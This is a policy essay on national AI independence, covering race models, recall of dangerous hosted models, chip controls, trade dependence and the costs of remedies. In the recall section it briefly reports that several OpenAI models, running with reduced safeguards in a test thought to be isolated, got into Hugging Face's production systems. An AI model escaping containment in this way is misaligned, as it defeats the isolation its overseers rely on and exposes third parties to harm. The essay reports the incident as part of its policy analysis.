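*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in building the AI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while much of the added danger falls on everyone else. Gan works out how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory would accept it:

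hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is a monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning.

| Equal laboratories | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
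| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and the other two probabilities follow from it, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures. If every G20 country added a competitive laboratory, the result would be alarming.

But Gan assumes that every laboratory has the same technology and computing power, while Woodward and Rogoyski find that only the United States and China are credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the standard unit of frontier computing this year, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with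 about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer.

A developer that far back gives the leaders little reason to hurry. By Gan's formula, a newcomer three years behind three evenly matched leaders would have about a 1 in 46 chance of winning the prize. Similarly, according to the page on *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut corners when they learn that they are close.

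A lagging developer could still be careless with its own model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. This finding was exploratory, made after both preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the rival's last move predicted unsafe choices better than position did. Still, a minister could plausibly cut short the safety tests on a national model that is two years late.

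Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, unintentionally weakens the race argument in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026). He predicts that governments that rebuild the AI industry at home will end up with "subscale clones" of last year's breakthroughs. If he is right, they will waste a lot of money, but their clones won't make OpenAI or Anthropic go faster.

The race argument has more force against large blocs. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise 200 billion euros and seed four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. Together they would roughly match the 550,000 accelerators at Colossus 2, one American company's site. If Europe devoted all of them to one model, it might become a real competitor. Military programmes could also feed a race. Frazier argues that when governments treat AI as a security asset, they fund weapons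 first and cooperate less, which produces the hostile world that each of them feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that humanity could lose control of AI altogether during such an arms race. A model used for routine work such as drafting tax letters adds almost nothing to these dangers.

### Recalling a dangerous model

The best safety argument for dependence is that some mistakes come to light only after a model is released, when a hosted model can still be withdrawn. Suppose a new model turns out to give workable instructions for making a virus more deadly. If a few companies host it, one government order can remove it worldwide in an evening, as happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order can't remove copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, and anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards.

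The June order was a poor example of such a recall. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington acted without published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. According to Anthropic, weaker models that stayed on sale could find the same flaws. The order also restricted access by nationality, although a model too dangerous for a Canadian engineer to use is also too dangerous for a criminal in Texas. Other governments have no good reason to stay dependent for the sake of a recall power they can't predict or influence.

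That complaint is about how one government used the recall power, and a better-run recall would still be worth having. A country can become more independent without weakening that power further. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 adds nothing to what criminals already have, because the danger came when Moonshot published the weights. Independence does have an indirect effect, because governments that rely on open weights as insurance will resist any proposal to stop companies publishing them, even for models that nobody should publish.

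A developer can avoid this by delivering a private copy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells models that customers run in their own data centres, even without an internet connection, and it cannot revoke the service, according to Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026). The Pentagon's copies of Claude worked similarly. The public never gets the weights, so the developer can still withdraw the hosted version from everyone else. A government holding such a copy could promise to stop using it if testers from both countries agreed it was dangerous. It would also have to guard the copy, because a thief could publish it.

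Recalling a model only stops customers from using it. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models got into Hugging Face's production systems while running with reduced safeguards in a test the company believed was isolated. Withdrawing a model from foreign customers would not have prevented this.

Openness might even slow the race. In Gan's model, when all laboratories publish their discoveries immediately, they slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead. Gan doesn't expect this in practice, since real releases come late and companies keep some research private.

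### Chips as a brake

Any limit on AI development needs a way to detect violations, and a hundred thousand chips are harder to hide than software. Nvidia and TSMC supply most AI chips, so a few governments could block sales to a company or country that broke the limit. If ten countries had their own chip industries, all ten would have to cooperate to block sales.

This became less hypothetical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), while policymakers' reactions were more mixed (White 2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. He wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are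 "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If a legislature set such a requirement, control of chips could help extend it to developers abroad.

So far the United States has used its control of chips to stay ahead. Testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits America's lead in computing power partly to export controls and says democracies must lead.

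In a 2025 interview with Schneider, of the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, Amodei said that wanting this lead and fearing a race "aren't really opposed", because his worry was about America and China being equally matched. There is some support for this. The players who were ahead in the experiment took fewer risks, and in the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), racing is the dominant outcome when the rivals are close to parity. Both countries would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other would carry on, and a country with a comfortable lead has less to fear from pausing.

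However, an export ban can't slow the companies inside the country that imposes it. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no speed limit or penalties, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all of them. Even Amodei, in another essay, calls chip controls and similar measures that safety advocates have pursued "not enough". Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning.

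Congress could set a limit for American companies whether or not Portugal depends on American chips. Portugal's fallback wouldn't interfere with that limit either, because serving Kimi K3 efficiently would take 64 chips, and a frontier cluster has over a thousand times as many. Many national programmes also run on Nvidia hardware, so they don't remove the chokepoint.

Any limit on American AI laboratories would have to involve other countries. Taiwan makes the chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, so a treaty that included both governments could in principle enforce a limit on American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. No such treaty exists, and one would be harder to enforce if the United States moved the whole supply chain home. Frazier reports that OpenAI and others have encouraged it to begin doing so. On this point, American independence threatens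 safety more than anything Europe or India is planning.

### Does mutual dependence keep the peace?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that a war between great trading nations would ruin both winner and loser. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other but went to war four years later. Their war doesn't rule out a more modest version of the argument, in which dependence makes war more expensive but not impossible.

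A Chinese invasion of Taiwan that stopped the island's chip factories would do enormous damage to the United States, China and everyone who buys from either. If both powers had equally good factories at home, a war over Taiwan would do them less damage, and they might be less careful to avoid one. This risk is an objection to making every country self-sufficient.

The argument that mutual dependence keeps the peace assumes that both sides would suffer if trade stopped. Farrell and Newman's work on hubs shows why most AI dependence doesn't fit that assumption. A state that controls a hub can hurt a small country with little harm to itself. This makes coercion easier, and coercion can provoke war, as the oil embargo on Japan in 1941 may have done. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependent states stay peaceful while they expect trade to continue and become dangerous when they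 expect it to stop. By that reasoning, the unexplained order of June 2026 did more to weaken the peaceful effect of AI trade than any sovereign data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how coercion pushes states to end their dependence, and how repeated coercion makes them do so faster.

A modest fallback keeps most of the trade. The example country with 25 domestic units of AI capacity would still buy 110 from American firms, so both sides would have as much to lose as before, but the country's hospitals and power grid would no longer be part of the bargaining.

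### What each remedy removes and adds

The four objections weigh more heavily on some remedies than on others.

| Remedy | Cost | Danger it removes | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic fallback for vital functions | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a hosted model | Planted behaviour in foreign weights, and no host watching for misuse |
| Treaty guarantees of access | Little money, some concessions | Arbitrary cut-offs, including loss of testing access | False confidence if the supplier breaks its word |
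| Pooled regional computing | Shared, up to billions | Fallbacks too expensive for a small state | A new hub, a new target and perhaps a new racer |
| National frontier model | One to three billion dollars per model by late 2027, and rising | Reliance on foreign weights | Another racer, and less money for everything else |

The fallback does best because most governments can afford it, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, and it protects the functions whose loss could kill people. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest a few cheaper additions. A body that can test models costs tens of millions of dollars a year, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions. National control of data, with the legal power to audit AI systems, mainly requires laws and institutions. A fallback does make a government harder to stop, which would be bad if that government were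 using it to build weapons. But a machine just large enough to run hospital and grid software couldn't train a leading model.

A fallback can't restore access to a foreign developer's unreleased models, so a country needs an agreement for that. Woodward and Rogoyski ask Washington for published criteria, consultation and exemptions, and they also want remedies when a supplier breaks the terms. Frazier would make a country justify withholding technology, instead of making its partners justify receiving it. Countries that accepted more transparency would reach higher tiers and get more advanced technology, with inspections to check compliance. Such an agreement could preserve most of what is valuable in the June power by including a recall rule that applied equally to American and foreign users of a dangerous model.

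One popular answer to why Washington would sign is that middle powers have something to trade, such as Europe's factories and the data they produce. The economist Cristina Caffarra disagrees in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She argues against the idea that America should build the models, Europe should supply the factories, and a contract should divide the profits. In her view, profits go to the side with more bargaining power, bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. A factory that has built one company's model into all its systems has no alternative left. She also notes that Europeans expected fair terms from search engines and app stores and didn't get them.

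Caffarra's reasoning about profits also applies to promises of access. A guarantee is worth roughly what its holder could do if the other side broke it, so a government should build a fallback before it negotiates, or at least at the same time. Her argument is weaker for the parts of the supply chain where the Americans have no alternative. Nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines, so by her logic the Dutch should have a strong bargaining position. They can't use it freely, since Washington already has a large say in where ASML sells, but it is a better position than offering factory data.

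Helberg rejects AI independence as a goal. He criticises a plan, which he attributes to the United Nations, for every country to own an "irreducible minimum" of computers, data and models. He would rather see trusted partners specialise, and he designed the Pax Silica initiative for that purpose. His example is 5G, where the United States had no national maker of network equipment, bought the equipment from allies and built profitable software on top.

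This is a persuasive argument against forty governments each paying for a national champion. Tanner and colleagues agree that almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, and they warn of stranded public investment. But America could choose among several allied equipment makers, and none of their governments was likely to cut it off. Helberg's essay appeared on 23 June, eleven days after the Commerce Department's letter, while Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere, and he doesn't mention the episode. Tanner and colleagues draw a more useful conclusion from the same facts, recommending spreading purchases across suppliers and using common technical standards. This would shorten a hospital's substitution time by making it easier to move its software from one model to another.

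Pooling AI capacity makes sense for small states, but it saves less than it seems to. Suppose ten countries each need 20 units of capacity for essential work and together buy 40. The pool can easily cover two of them if their own systems fail at different times. But an American order cutting off access would hit all ten at once, and the pool would cover only a fifth of what they need. To protect against that, they would have to buy close to the full 200 units, so they would save mainly on engineers, testing and spare parts. They should also put the machines in at least two countries, because drones could attack a single site and its host government could cut off the other members.

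Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wants democracies to back a few shared "champions" instead of spreading their money. Cohere agreed in April to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, two months after Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation. Gomez would profit from this advice, but a developer answerable to two governments is harder for either one to use as a weapon. If those governments then paid it to catch up with OpenAI, they would add another competitor to the race, which raises the risk in Gan's model.

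A national frontier model is the worst buy for almost every country. If a training run costs a billion dollars in 2027, one run a year through 2030 would cost about 23 billion dollars in total if costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the slower long-run rate that Woodward and Rogoyski give, and about 60 billion if they grow 3.5-fold. Those totals don't include the data centres or most of the staff, and the chips would still come from abroad.

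Waiting to train a model is much cheaper than training one now. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a model that costs a billion dollars to train today should need only about an eighth as much computing power in two years. A model that arrives two years later is good enough for dose warnings and grid forecasts, but less useful in cyber defence, where attackers may have the newest models. Even there, Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with limited money would almost certainly get more protection by fixing basic weaknesses in its infrastructure than by training a model.
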